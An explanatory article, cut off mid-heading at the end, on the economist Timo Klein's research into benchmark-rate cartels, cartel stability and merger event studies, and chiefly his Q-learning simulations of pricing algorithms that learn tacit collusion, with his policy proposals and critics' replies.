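# Timo Klein: career and work of an economist who studied algorithmic pricing collusion

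## Education and doctoral research in Amsterdam

Timo Klein is a Dutch competition economist who works at the consultancy Oxera and teaches at Utrecht University. He is known for his doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam, in which simulated pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to set high prices and keep them high without communicating. The RAND Journal of Economics published that work in 2021.

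### Explicit and tacit collusion

Competition economics is the economic analysis used in competition law, which covers cartels, mergers and abuse of a dominant position. An economist in this field might estimate how much a cartel's customers overpaid, or assess whether a merger of two phone companies would raise bills. Nobody can observe what prices would have been without the cartel or the merger, so much of the work is building models to infer them.

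Competitors collude when they keep prices above the level that competition would produce. In explicit collusion, they do this by communicating or by agreement, which is illegal; in the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans it. In tacit collusion, they do it without communicating. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can each see that a price cut will win customers only until the other matches it, so neither cuts, and drivers pay more than they would if the stations competed.

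Tacit collusion hurts drivers as much as a secret agreement would, but the law generally leaves it alone. Any sensible business considers how its rivals are likely to react, and a judge can hardly order a firm to set prices as if it had no rivals. A firm can, however, refrain from phoning or messaging its rivals, and an investigator can find evidence of such contact. This legal approach costs consumers little as long as tacit collusion is rare, and economists have mostly expected it in markets with very few sellers. Pricing software could make it more common. Klein's thesis, in a passage that the University of Amsterdam quoted in *ASE researcher discusses novel collusion issues in PhD defense ceremony* (2020), describes self-learning algorithms that work out how to keep prices high as "akin to collusion, but without any overt act of communication".

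### Training and early posts

Klein took a bachelor's degree in economics and business at the University of Amsterdam (2009–13), with a minor in law and economics, and then a master's in the political economy of Europe at the London School of Economics (2013–14). He next took a research master's at the Tinbergen Institute (2014–16), the graduate school that the University of Amsterdam, the VU University Amsterdam and Erasmus University Rotterdam run together. He specialised there in finance and industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete.

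In the summer of 2015, halfway through that degree, he interned at the consultancy Frontier Economics, where he did analysis for projects on EU merger clearance, cartel allegations and the estimation of damages. From that September until February 2020, he taught one day a week in Amsterdam. His courses included game theory, econometrics, regulation and industrial organisation.

Klein did his doctorate from 2016 to 2020, interrupting it from October 2018 to February 2019 for a traineeship with the Chief Economist Team, the economists who advise on cases in the European Commission's competition department. He gave methodological support in a major antitrust case and an in-depth (Phase II) merger investigation. A later company profile, Oxera's *Dr Timo Klein*, says only that he "worked in" the team. The profile's case list for those years includes a framework for judging excessive prices in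 pharmaceuticals and an assessment of merger efficiencies in telecoms, which fits the description of the traineeship. He learned some of the computing for his research at summer schools, on machine learning in Maastricht in 2018 and on statistical learning in Aarhus in 2019.

### The dissertation

Klein defended his thesis, *Essays in competition economics*, on 2 October 2020, in a ceremony held partly online because of the pandemic. The 203-page thesis contains four essays, on pricing algorithms, the rigging of financial benchmark rates, the stability of cartels and the leniency of US merger control.

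Maarten Pieter Schinkel, a professor of economics whose University of Amsterdam profile also lists a post as deputy economic counsel to the board of the Dutch competition authority, supervised Klein's thesis on colluding algorithms. Maurice Bun, an econometrician, co-supervised it. The committee included Joseph Harrington of the University of Pennsylvania, a leading theorist of collusion, Ulrich Schwalbe of the University of Hohenheim, and three Amsterdam professors: Arnoud den Boer, Sander Onderstal and Jan Tuinstra. Schwalbe had reviewed the literature and concluded that algorithmic collusion was far harder to achieve than legal scholars tended to assume. Den Boer and Schinkel later published criticism of their own.

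### How banks could rig a benchmark rate

Libor and Euribor were set up to measure what large banks pay to borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks submitted quotes, and an agent dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) estimate that contracts with a face value of hundreds of trillions of dollars depend on the two rates. The panel banks held many such contracts, so each bank helped set a rate that affected its own profits.

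When the manipulation came to light in 2008, most people blamed rogue traders. American and European authorities largely treated the cases as fraudulent reporting, and only the European Commission pursued panel banks for collusion. There was good reason to doubt that a whole panel could run a cartel. Members of an ordinary cartel all want a higher price, but a panel bank may gain from a higher rate one day and a lower rate another, depending on what its trading desks around the world hold. On any given day, some banks will want a higher rate while others want a lower one. Lexxion's *EURIBOR Cartel*, a legal commentary on the Commission's case, adds that traders' interests can even conflict with those of their own bank.

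Boot, Klein and Schinkel (2017), in *Collusive Benchmark Rates Fixing*, used cartel theory to show how the banks could get round this. The members first exchange information, so they learn where the rate is heading before the market does. Each member then adjusts its portfolio to profit from the move. This front running, as the paper calls it, makes money at the expense of outsiders and brings the members' interests closer together.

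Suppose bank A holds contracts on €10 billion that pay it the three-month rate, and bank B has to pay that rate. If the rate rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, A gains €250,000 over the quarter and B loses the same amount, so the two banks have no joint reason to raise it. But if B learns of the rise in advance, it can buy contracts like A's on €20 billion from outsiders at the old price. B then also gains €250,000 overall, and the outsiders lose €500,000.

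Once their portfolios are in place, the members still have to produce the rate that maximises their joint profit. Banks must be able to justify their quotes, so designated banks carry out real transactions at distorted rates to support the quotes they submit. The cartel's gains have to cover the cost of these transactions. On some days, one bank's exposure is so extreme that the members cannot find a set of quotes that all of them will stick to. They then quote independently for a while before colluding again.

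In the 2017 version, these lapses look like a weakness of the cartel. In the 2019 revision, Boot and colleagues make the lapses part of an equilibrium of continuous collusion and find that every bank on the panel would want to take part. They also became more critical of the reforms to the rate-setting rules. One reform widened the class of transactions on which banks may base their quotes. The three economists first thought that it might reduce the level of manipulation but make collusive quoting more frequent. By 2019 they warned that this change, and averaging over fewer of the middle quotes, could unintentionally help a cartel.

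The paper models how a panel-wide cartel could work but does not provide evidence that one existed, so the University of Amsterdam's headline, *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017), overstates its findings. The model does offer a testable prediction that unusually volatile rates may be a sign of collusion, and Schinkel hoped to build statistical tests on it for central banks and victims. Lexxion is less hopeful about detection, arguing that intermittent collusion may leave no trace in the rates.

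### Cartels that want a margin

The third essay, also with Schinkel, is about cartels in general. In the textbook theory, a cartel member that keeps to the high price earns *G* more in every period than it would under competition. If it undercuts the others, it earns a further *D* on top of the collusive profit, but only once, because the cartel then collapses into competition. The firm keeps to the high price if it values future profits enough, which means that its discount factor (the value today of a euro that arrives next period) has to be at least *D* / (*D* + *G*). The lower this threshold, the more easily a cartel survives.

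But the formula often does not clearly show which industries to watch. For instance, lower production costs raise the profit from colluding, but they also raise the profit from cheating. Investigators commonly suspect that cartels flourish where products are standardised and cheap to make. According to *Cartel Stability by a Margin* (2018), existing theory gave no basis for that suspicion.

Klein and Schinkel changed one assumption, so that firms in their model collude only if collusion beats competition by some margin. They give several reasons why a firm would require this margin: running a cartel costs money, market conditions may change, members may fall out, and authorities or victims may seek fines or damages that nobody can estimate beforehand.

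A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If a firm bears the margin *m* as a cost in every period in which it colludes, the threshold becomes (*D* + *m*) / (*D* + *G*). When *G* and *D* are both 4, the threshold is 0.5 without a margin and 0.625 with a margin of 1. If production costs then fall and both gains double to 8, the threshold stays at 0.5 without a margin but drops to about 0.56 with it. The cartel becomes easier to sustain because the margin stays the same size while the profits around it grow.

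*Cartel Stability by a Margin* (Klein and Schinkel, 2018) describes this effect in general terms. A margin gives the gains from collusion more weight relative to the gains from cheating. Klein and Schinkel find that lower marginal cost and less product differentiation then generally widen the scope for collusion, within ranges that the paper specifies. They advise authorities to concentrate on industries with standardised products and low input costs. The 2018 version also concludes that the cost savings companies often cite to defend a merger could make later collusion in the industry more likely, which complicates merger control.

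The advice is trustworthy to the extent that real cartels demand a margin that stays fixed when their profits change. In the calculation above, if the margin doubled when profits doubled, the threshold would stay at 0.625 and the result would no longer hold. Some items on the list, such as the inconvenience of secret meetings, probably are fixed. Liability for damages seems less so, because it tends to rise with the overcharge.

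### Stock prices and US mergers

Klein's last essay was empirical. Many economists suspected that US authorities had let too many harmful mergers through, but there was little direct evidence, because checking a merger's effect on prices years later is slow and expensive. In *Event Studies in Merger Analysis*, Klein (2020) instead used the share prices of the merging firms' competitors to infer what investors expected at the time.

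The reasoning goes back to a 1990 model by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro. A merger that makes the merged firm more efficient benefits consumers at competitors' expense, but one that mainly reduces competition lets every remaining firm profit by charging more. A jump in competitors' share prices on the day of the announcement is therefore a bad sign for consumers.

Others had tried this before, with mixed results. Robert Stillman examined 11 mergers that US authorities had challenged, found that competitors' shares had risen in only one case, and inferred that the authorities were too strict. Klein objects that the early studies often used only a few dozen mergers, even though the effect is small and share prices are noisy. He also objects that most of them identified competitors by official industry codes, which are a poor guide to who competes with whom.

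Klein started with 98,123 transactions between 1997 and 2017 and kept the 3,794 completed takeovers worth at least a billion dollars. He then dropped targets missing from his data on competitors, mostly because they had no stock market listing, and deals for which those data gave no measure of similarity between the two parties. This left 1,751 deals. The competitor data came from Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips, who compare the product descriptions that listed US companies must file every year. The more vocabulary two companies share, the closer competitors they are likely to be. Klein selected the three closest competitors of each target.

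For each competitor, he estimated how its shares normally moved with the S&P 500 over a period that ended 51 days before the announcement. From 50 days before the announcement to 30 days after it, he subtracted the return this relationship predicted from the actual return and added up the differences. He started before the announcement to capture the effects of leaks and rumours.

The three closest competitors gained up to about one percent on average, and more distant ones did not gain. The rise was also larger for competitors in concentrated markets. Klein measured concentration by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. From 50 days before the announcement to five days after it, returns were about 0.4 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in the index. The link is statistically strong in three of the five time windows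 he tried and weak in the other two.

The argument depends mostly on that second result, because competitors' shares can rise for reasons unrelated to market power. Investors may expect the competitors to be bought next. Klein tested for this by checking which competitors became takeover targets within one year or five, and found a clear link only in the narrowest window. Another explanation comes from a 2019 study by François Derrien and three colleagues, who found that competitors' shares rise when the target is a listed company but not when it is private. They interpret the purchase of a listed company as a sign that similar listed companies are undervalued. Every target in Klein's sample was listed, so their explanation would also predict the average gain of one percent. They also found no significant link with concentration, though they measured it with the industry codes that Klein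 distrusts. He does not claim to have ruled out their explanation. He calls his result circumstantial evidence that US merger control has been too lenient overall, and says that a detailed review is still indispensable for judging any single merger.

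## The Q-learning pricing paper, 2018 to 2021

Klein first released his thesis essay on pricing algorithms, *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, as a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper on 21 June 2018. A revision that September, *Assessing Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had the subtitle "Q-Learning Under Short-Run Price Commitments". By November 2020 the subtitle was "Q-Learning Under Sequential Pricing". Both subtitles refer to the paper's assumption that a firm must keep its price while its rival moves. In February 2021 Oxera listed the article as conditionally accepted by the RAND Journal of Economics. The journal published *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* on 9 August 2021, in volume 52, number 3, pages 538 to 558.

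Ulrich Schwalbe and other sceptics of algorithmic collusion pointed to a coordination problem. Competitors have to settle on one of many possible high prices and on a way to defend it. In laboratory experiments, people find this hard to do without talking.

High prices in a simulation were not enough to answer the sceptics, so Klein also checked whether either algorithm could have earned more by behaving differently. In 2008 the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had found that competing Q-learning algorithms kept prices up even when they had no memory and so could not have punished a competitor for undercutting. Those algorithms may simply have failed to learn how to compete.

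### A market in which firms take turns

Klein took his market from a 1988 model by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. Firm 1 can change its price in odd-numbered periods and firm 2 in even-numbered ones, so each price stays fixed for two periods. Klein argues that this sequential pricing suits software better than the usual assumption of simultaneous moves, because two algorithms are unlikely to update at exactly the same time.

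Prices run from 0 to 1 in equal intervals. The main simulations use six intervals, giving seven possible prices: 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 5/6 and 1. Customers buy 1 − *p* units, where *p* is the lower of the two firms' prices. They buy only from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. The firms' combined profit is therefore *p*(1 − *p*). The most a cartel could earn is 0.125 per firm per period, when both firms charge 1/2.

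For the competitive benchmark, Klein used the most competitive of the Edgeworth price cycles in Maskin and Tirole's theory. In these cycles, firms gradually undercut each other until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. Klein did not use pricing at cost (here zero), which might be expected of firms that compete hard, because a firm that cares about future profits would do better to raise its price from there. Its rival would follow, and both would then earn something.

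With six intervals, the price in the benchmark cycle starts at 2/3 and falls through 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to 0, and then a firm raises its price back to 2/3. Combined profits over these five periods are 0, 0.25, 0.222, 0.139 and 0. The first is zero because the other firm is still charging 0. The average is about 0.061 per firm per period, roughly half of what a cartel would earn.

### How the algorithm learns

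Neither algorithm has information about the demand curve or how its rival will respond. Each is programmed only to maximise its own long-run profit, with a discount factor *δ* of 0.95.

Both firms use Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989 that uses trial and error to estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. The algorithm stores its estimates in a table, where the entry *Q*(*p*, *s*) is the estimated total discounted profit from charging *p* when the rival charges *s*, assuming the firm makes the best choices it can afterwards. With seven possible prices for each firm, the table has 49 entries, all starting at zero.

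Once the rival has responded with a new price *s′*, the algorithm revises the entry it has just used:

*Q*(*p*, *s*) ← (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*p*, *s*) + *α* · [*π*(*p*, *s*) + *δ* · *π*(*p*, *s′*) + *δ*² · max *Q*(*p′*, *s′*)]

The new entry is a weighted average of the old estimate and a fresh one. The fresh estimate, in square brackets, combines the profit before the rival responds, the profit in the period after it responds, and the highest entry in the table for the situation the firm then faces. Klein set the step size *α*, which is the weight on the fresh estimate, at 0.3.

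For example, suppose both firms charge 1/2, one cuts its price to 1/3, and the rival matches the cut. The firm that cut first earns 0.222 while it has the market to itself and 0.111 once the rival matches. Suppose also that its old estimate for this move was 2.5 and that its highest entry against a rival charging 1/3 is 2.0. These two values are invented, but the profits follow from the demand curve. The fresh estimate is 0.222 + 0.95 × 0.111 + 0.9025 × 2.0, or about 2.13. The revised entry is 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 2.13, or about 2.39.

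If both firms stay at 1/2 for ever, each earns 0.125 / (1 − 0.95) = 2.5. The estimated value of the cut is now lower than that, so an algorithm that has learned the value of staying at 1/2 will stay. This result depends on the assumed value of 2.0, which represents a market where prices remain low for some time after the cut. If the firms quickly returned to 1/2 and this value were above about 2.41, the new estimate would exceed 2.5 and undercutting would be more profitable.

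The algorithm picks one of the seven prices at random with probability *ε*, and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. If it always picked the price with the highest entry, it would learn little about the other prices. In period *t*, *ε* = (1 − *θ*)^*t*. Klein chose *θ* so that *ε* falls from 100% at the start of a run to 0.1% halfway through and 0.0001% at the end. In a run of 500,000 periods, *ε* halves about every 25,000 periods.

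Theorists have proved that, under mild conditions, a single Q-learning algorithm will find the best response to a rival with a fixed strategy. The proof does not cover two algorithms that learn at the same time, because each keeps changing the conditions the other is adapting to, so Klein had to run simulations.

### Collusion at a fixed price

Klein simulated the market 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. At the end of each run, he held one algorithm's strategy fixed, calculated the best possible response to it, and compared this with what the other algorithm was doing. He then repeated the test with the roles reversed. If both algorithms were responding as well as possible, the run had ended in a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. He counted it as a collusive equilibrium if profits were also above the competitive benchmark.

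By this standard, 667 runs ended in collusion, all at a fixed price. In 241 of them, the firms earned the maximum joint profit. Most of the runs that did not reach a Nash equilibrium ended in price cycles.

Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the simulation with the same settings and looked at where prices ended up. Prices settled at a fixed 1/3 in 420 runs, 1/2 in 252 and 2/3 in 33, and cycled in the other 295. At 1/3, each firm earns 0.111, or 89% of the cartel profit. At 2/3, customers pay more than a cartel would charge, yet the firms earn less than they would at 1/2. The algorithms can evidently coordinate on a price without finding the most profitable one.

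For Klein, as for most economists, collusion also requires a reward-punishment strategy, in which a firm keeps its price high as long as its rival does and cuts it for a time if the rival undercuts. To test for this, Klein took the 241 runs at the joint maximum, forced firm 1 to cut its price once, and let both algorithms continue with the strategies they had learned. Firm 1 gained at first, but its cut set off a downward spiral in prices, and it lost more in the price war than it had gained. Within several periods the price was back at 1/2. The recovery looks gradual on a graph of the average price, but in each run the price jumped back in a single step.

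Firm 1 was bound to lose, because Klein had selected runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium, where by definition no firm can profit by deviating alone. The test is informative because it shows that the rival responds with lower prices, which last long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating.

The effect of the discount factor also suggests that future punishment keeps prices high. When Klein reduced the weight on future profits far enough, the algorithms consistently settled on the competitive outcome, as cartel theory predicts. Learning broke down when the discount factor was very close to 1. Step sizes near 0 or 1 generally gave lower profits and fewer equilibria than a step size of 0.3, because the algorithm either learned too slowly or forgot too quickly.

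### Price cycles

With only seven prices, the smallest possible cut from 1/2 takes a third off the price. With 24 intervals, a firm can undercut by about 8% and earn 0.248 in the first period, almost the whole cartel profit, so undercutting is more tempting. The algorithms also have more to learn, since the table grows from 49 entries to 625.

When Klein used 24 intervals, almost no run ended in a Nash equilibrium. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the algorithms now produced Edgeworth price cycles, in which many small cuts are followed by a large jump. In the RAND Journal abstract, Klein (2021) was more careful on this point than in the November 2020 abstract, adding that the algorithms reach collusive equilibria "when the set of discrete prices is limited".

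In these cycles the same firm always raises the price. That firm gives up its sales until the rival moves, and the rival can then slightly undercut the new price and take the whole market, so each firm would rather the other raised its price first. In Maskin and Tirole's theory, both firms randomise between waiting and raising the price, so either may end up raising it. A trained Q-learning algorithm no longer randomises and always responds to a given rival price in the same way. If it has learned to raise its price sharply when prices reach a certain low point, it will do so in every cycle, to its rival's benefit.

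The rival generally earns about as much as a cartel member, or more, and its strategy is the best response to the other firm's. The firm that raises the price earns less and could do better with a different strategy, so these runs are not Nash equilibria.

Customers pay too much in either case, but the cycles are weaker evidence of collusion than the fixed prices. A company would have good reason to replace an algorithm that kept giving up profits to its competitor. Yet the cycles may be more realistic, because real sellers have far more than seven prices to choose from. Klein points out that petrol prices often follow a similar pattern, in markets where economists have long suspected tacit collusion.

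### Comparison with simultaneous pricing

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and two co-authors were working on the same question with a more conventional model. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) also uses Q-learning, but its firms set prices simultaneously and sell somewhat different products.

The timing of moves affects what an algorithm has to remember. In Klein's model, the rival's price is still in force when a firm moves. The firm needs that price to work out its own profit, and it can also punish a price cut by responding to it. When firms move simultaneously, last period's prices don't affect current profits, and an algorithm can punish a cut only if it remembers those prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore let each algorithm base its price on both firms' previous prices. With 15 possible prices, this takes a table of 3,375 entries. Klein also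 tried adding the firm's own previous price to his model. Average profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer runs ended in a Nash equilibrium.

The two studies broadly agree. Calvano and colleagues found that profits were 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. When Siegieda repeated Klein's simulation, the average profit was 0.109, about 75% of the way, although the two studies define the competitive level differently. About half of the runs in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment ended in a Nash equilibrium, compared with two-thirds of Klein's runs.

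Their evidence of punishment is stronger than Klein's in one respect. They forced price cuts in all 1,000 runs of that experiment, including those that had not ended in a Nash equilibrium, where a cut could have been profitable. The cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When they removed the algorithms' memory, profits fell close to the competitive level. They also tested larger markets, which Klein did not. Profits still covered 64% of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly level with three firms and 56% with four.

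Calvano and colleagues question Klein's assumption that firms take turns setting prices, with each unable to change its price while its rival moves, because software can change prices very quickly. They add that this commitment may itself make coordination easier, as theory and laboratory experiments suggest. Their own results show that Q-learning algorithms can collude without it, so turn-taking cannot fully explain Klein's findings.

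### Limits of the method

Klein offers Q-learning as a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm sets prices with Q-learning alone, partly because of the time and money it would take. The algorithm revises only one entry at a time, and it experiments without regard to cost, sometimes giving the product away or charging a price at which nobody buys. Under Klein's exploration rule, a run of 500,000 periods includes about 36,000 random prices. If one firm changed its price every minute, the run would last almost a year, and at one change an hour it would last 57 years. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in Management Science, later made the time needed a central objection.

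The simulated market also never changes. In a real market, competitors enter and leave, and costs and demand shift, so the algorithm might have to adapt what it has learned. Klein expects Q-learning to have more trouble finding good strategies as markets become more complex.

A firm also cannot know the outcome in advance, because identical algorithms with identical settings ended up at different fixed prices or in price cycles, depending on their early random choices. Klein compared the algorithms with the human subjects of a 2011 laboratory experiment on a similar market and found that the algorithms did not outperform them.

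Klein suggests two ways to make learning more practical. Firms could first train their algorithms in a simulated market, as developers do with programs that play board games. They could also give the algorithm a model of demand or of how competitors learn, so that it has less to discover by trial and error. He left both for future research. Training in a simulation would spare a firm the expensive experiments, but the algorithm would be used against real competitors whose behaviour it had not been trained on.

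## Klein's views on competition policy, and the replies of critics

In July 2020, a year before the RAND Journal published his Q-learning paper, Klein wrote *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, an essay for competition lawyers and economists, some of whom thought the worry about algorithmic collusion was hype. Klein (2020) argues that part of the confusion came from people having different kinds of software in mind.

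### Three kinds of pricing software

The simplest pricing software follows rules that the seller writes, such as "stay 1% below the cheapest competitor". Amazon and many other online marketplaces offer such rules to their sellers. The seller remains in full control, so the software will collude only if someone programs it to.

Static optimisation algorithms estimate how a seller's profit depends on its price, and may try slightly higher or lower prices to collect data. They maximise only current-period profit. Collusion relies on the threat of later retaliation, so in theory these algorithms cannot learn it.

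Pricing programs can still set prices too high if their model of the market is wrong. They often track only competitors that sell the same product and ignore close substitutes. Suppose two shops sell similar kettles and their software happens to try a higher price in the same week. Neither shop loses many customers, because the other kettle has become more expensive too. Each program may then underestimate how sensitive customers are to price and keep its price high.

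Klein's concern about autonomous collusion applies to dynamic optimisation algorithms, such as Q-learning. These algorithms are designed to maximise long-run profit while taking competitors' reactions into account, so they can learn to punish a competitor for undercutting.

### Answers to the sceptics

The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel had called algorithmic collusion "fundamentally unimportant", partly because there were hardly any cases of it. Klein agreed that cases were rare. The clearest one involved online poster sellers in the United States and Britain, who had used simple pricing rules to carry out a price agreement. Prosecutors relied on the sellers' emails, as they would have in any other cartel case.

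Klein replied that a lack of proof did not show that collusion was absent. He found it perhaps even suspicious that so few cases had surfaced when collusion was so profitable and seemed so easy. This suspicion proves little, since there would also be few cases if collusion were rare. His better argument was that authorities generally cannot prosecute tacit collusion, so the number of cases is no guide to how common it is. RepricerExpress, a company that sells pricing software to Amazon sellers, advertised features to "detect and avoid a price war".

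Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought existing law was good enough. She suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not do something, the algorithm may not do it either. Klein accepted that this test works for the poster sellers, but pointed out that software had made their agreement much easier to run. Managers who leave the details to software also need to exchange fewer messages, so investigators have less evidence to find.

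Ohlhausen's test does not help with tacit collusion. Bob may legally keep his prices high because he expects his competitors to do the same, so under the test an algorithm may too. Klein thought that the law could be stricter with the algorithm, because an investigator can examine its strategy but not Bob's thoughts.

The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis doubted that algorithms could collude by themselves. Two legal scholars, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, had joked about two neural networks forming a silent friendship. Kühn and Tadelis argued that the networks would face endless possible equilibria and have no way to agree on one. Klein answered with his own simulations and those of Calvano and colleagues, in which algorithms had settled on high prices by trial and error.

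Klein agreed with the sceptics that, given the limits of Q-learning, any immediate concern about truly autonomous collusion "would indeed be overblown". But he thought the practical problems could eventually be solved.

Klein also opposed sweeping bans on pricing software, which can lower costs, help sellers manage their stock and match supply to demand. EU law lets authorities treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal "by object", without proving harmful effects. Klein thought it would be a mistake to treat algorithmic pricing this way, or to regulate it across all sectors. He wanted more evidence first, from cases, market studies and academic research.

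### Proposals in the Q-learning paper

In the November 2020 version of the Q-learning paper, Klein recommended more specifically that competition authorities investigate which pricing algorithms companies use and what effects they have. Several authorities already had the power to do this, and the European Commission was consulting on a similar power. Klein pointed to an early version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Where two competing stations had both adopted it, margins rose by 28%.

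A regulator could also restrict the information that an algorithm uses. In Klein's model, collusion would end if both firms had to update their prices at the same moment and could not take past prices into account. Each firm could then undercut the other without retaliation. The rule would need both parts, because the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues collude under simultaneous pricing. Even with both parts, prices might stay high, as they did among Waltman and Kaymak's algorithms without memory.

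Another option is to forbid firms from using competitors' prices at all. This would prevent collusion in Klein's model, but he warned that it could backfire with static algorithms, which may overcharge because they ignore competitors. He also saw promise in redesigning marketplaces. In simulations by Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest, an online platform gave sellers who cut their prices a prominent position for longer. This made undercutting more attractive, and both customers and the platform gained.

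Klein's last proposal was to reconsider what antitrust law should look for. Following Joseph Harrington and others, he divided collusion between people into three stages: competitors communicate, they adopt strategies that support a high price, and prices rise. The law concentrates on communication because the other stages are hard to prove. The strategies exist only in managers' heads, and prices may have risen for innocent reasons, such as higher costs.

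Algorithms that learn to collude by themselves never communicate, so a law that depends on finding communication will miss them. But an authority could test a company's pricing software directly by adapting the forced price cuts in Klein's simulations. It would feed the software a competitor's price cut and check whether the software starts a temporary price war and then returns to the high price. This could reveal a collusive strategy even if nobody at the company knew about it.

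Klein thought the same principle applied to bias and discrimination. An algorithm's decisions have to be specified far more precisely than a person's, and others can probe the specification. He expected the big challenge to be turning this into practical policy.

Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020), which Klein wrote that same month with his colleague Gareth Shier, is more reassuring. They argue that the forms of collusion hardest to prosecute are also the hardest to achieve. Managers can easily use software to carry out a price agreement, but they are likely to leave evidence behind. Self-learning algorithms would leave none, but had colluded only in simulations. A shared software supplier that coordinates its customers' prices falls between these two cases. Such coordination is illegal, but authorities have to prove that the customers were aware of the likely result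 when they handed over their pricing.

Klein and Shier warned that this trade-off could shift as software improved. Lawsuits over the arrangement with a shared supplier soon followed. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, count more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The plaintiffs claim that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents.

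### The criticism from Amsterdam

The most detailed criticism of this research came from Klein's supervisor, Maarten Pieter Schinkel, and Arnoud den Boer, a member of Klein's thesis committee. They and Janusz Meylahn of the University of Twente released *Artificial Collusion* as a discussion paper in December 2022, in which they thanked Klein for helpful discussions. *Management Science* published the final version online in June 2026 (Tinbergen Institute, *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition*, 2026).

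These critics mainly targeted the work of Calvano and colleagues, but wrote that their findings also apply to other papers, including Klein's, where those papers use similar Q-learning algorithms. Some of the objections apply to Klein's paper more than others do.

#### Learning takes too long

Calvano and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so all profits after period 165 add less than 0.1% to the total that a firm is trying to maximise. The algorithms need at least 400,000 periods to settle on their prices, and a firm with these preferences would have no reason to care about profits that far in the future.

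The figure of 165 depends on the profits in that model, but Klein used the same discount factor and is open to the same objection. By period 165 of his simulations, a euro of profit is worth about a fiftieth of a cent after discounting, and the algorithms still choose more than 99% of their prices at random.

Firms can profit from pricing at random without colluding. In the model of Calvano and colleagues, firms that price at random earn about a quarter more than they would under competition, because most of the prices they can choose from are above the competitive level. The effect is smaller in Klein's model, where two firms that choose at random from seven prices earn about 0.069 each per period, compared with 0.061 in his competitive benchmark.

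*Artificial Collusion* also uses a version of the model with only two prices to explain why learning takes so long. While a competitor sets most of its prices at random, there is little point in rewarding or punishing it, because its next price hardly depends on earlier outcomes. The most robust collusive strategy, which returns to the high price after a punishment, becomes an equilibrium only once the share of random prices falls below 29%. Both algorithms then have to discover the benefits of the high price through experiments that happen to occur at about the same time. Reducing the share of random prices faster left too little time for this and reduced collusion.

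One could instead assume that firms are more patient, which is reasonable if each period lasts only minutes. With a discount factor of 0.999975, profits would still matter after 400,000 periods. But in the two-price version, collusive equilibria disappeared as the discount factor approached 1. Learning had also failed in Klein's simulations when the discount factor was close to 1.

Den Boer and his co-authors also doubt Klein's suggestion that training in a simulated market could deal with slow and expensive learning. A program can practise Go by itself because the rules are known, but a firm has to learn from real customers how much they will buy at each price.

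#### Competitors have to use the same algorithm

In both models, each firm competes against a copy of its own algorithm. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel asked why a competitor would choose that algorithm if another one earned more. They tested Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses a price more often the more it has earned in the past and ignores what the competitor charged.

They measured profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning firms scored 0.49 each. When one switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and the other's fell to 0.26. With a discount factor of 0.95, switching made almost no difference.

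This comparison covers only the first 84,516 periods, the time over which profits matter at that discount factor. At the end, the Q-learning algorithm still chooses about 70% of its prices at random. Exp3 therefore beats an algorithm that is still learning. That is a good reason not to adopt Q-learning, but the test does not show how Exp3 would do against a Q-learning algorithm that had already learned to retaliate.

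They did not run this test in Klein's model. Klein had tried giving his two firms different step sizes, with similar results. His test for a Nash equilibrium covered only the strategies at the end of a run. He did not examine whether a competitor with different software could have done better during the run, and the November 2020 version of his paper does not list both firms' use of the same algorithm among its limitations.

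The firms in both models also start at the same moment, choose from the same prices and reduce their experimentation on the same schedule. Calvano and colleagues also fill the algorithms' initial tables with values that a firm could calculate only if it already knew how its profits depended on both firms' prices. Klein's tables start at zero, so this objection does not apply to his model. In 2022, den Boer and his co-authors expected the results to hold if firms chose their learning settings independently within natural bounds, but were less sure that they would hold if firms started at different times.

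#### A price war may not be a punishment

Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts and inferred punishment from the temporary, costly price wars that followed. *Artificial Collusion* gives an example in which this pattern is misleading.

Two firms can each charge a high or a low price. If someone forces firm A to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. A earns less than if it had never cut its price, so B seems to have punished it. But the high price is not an equilibrium, because A keeps its price high when B undercuts it, and B could therefore earn more by undercutting A forever.

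Klein's evidence does not have this weakness, because he forced price cuts only in runs that had ended in a Nash equilibrium. The example is more of a problem for his proposal to test companies' software. An authority that relied on a single forced price cut could mistake these two firms for a cartel. To check for a Nash equilibrium, as Klein did, it would need both firms' strategies.

The critics also found that more than half of their two-price simulations did not end in a collusive equilibrium, and objected to the claim that Q-learning "systematically" learns to collude. Klein himself had reported many runs without an equilibrium, especially with a larger set of prices.

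#### What counts as autonomous

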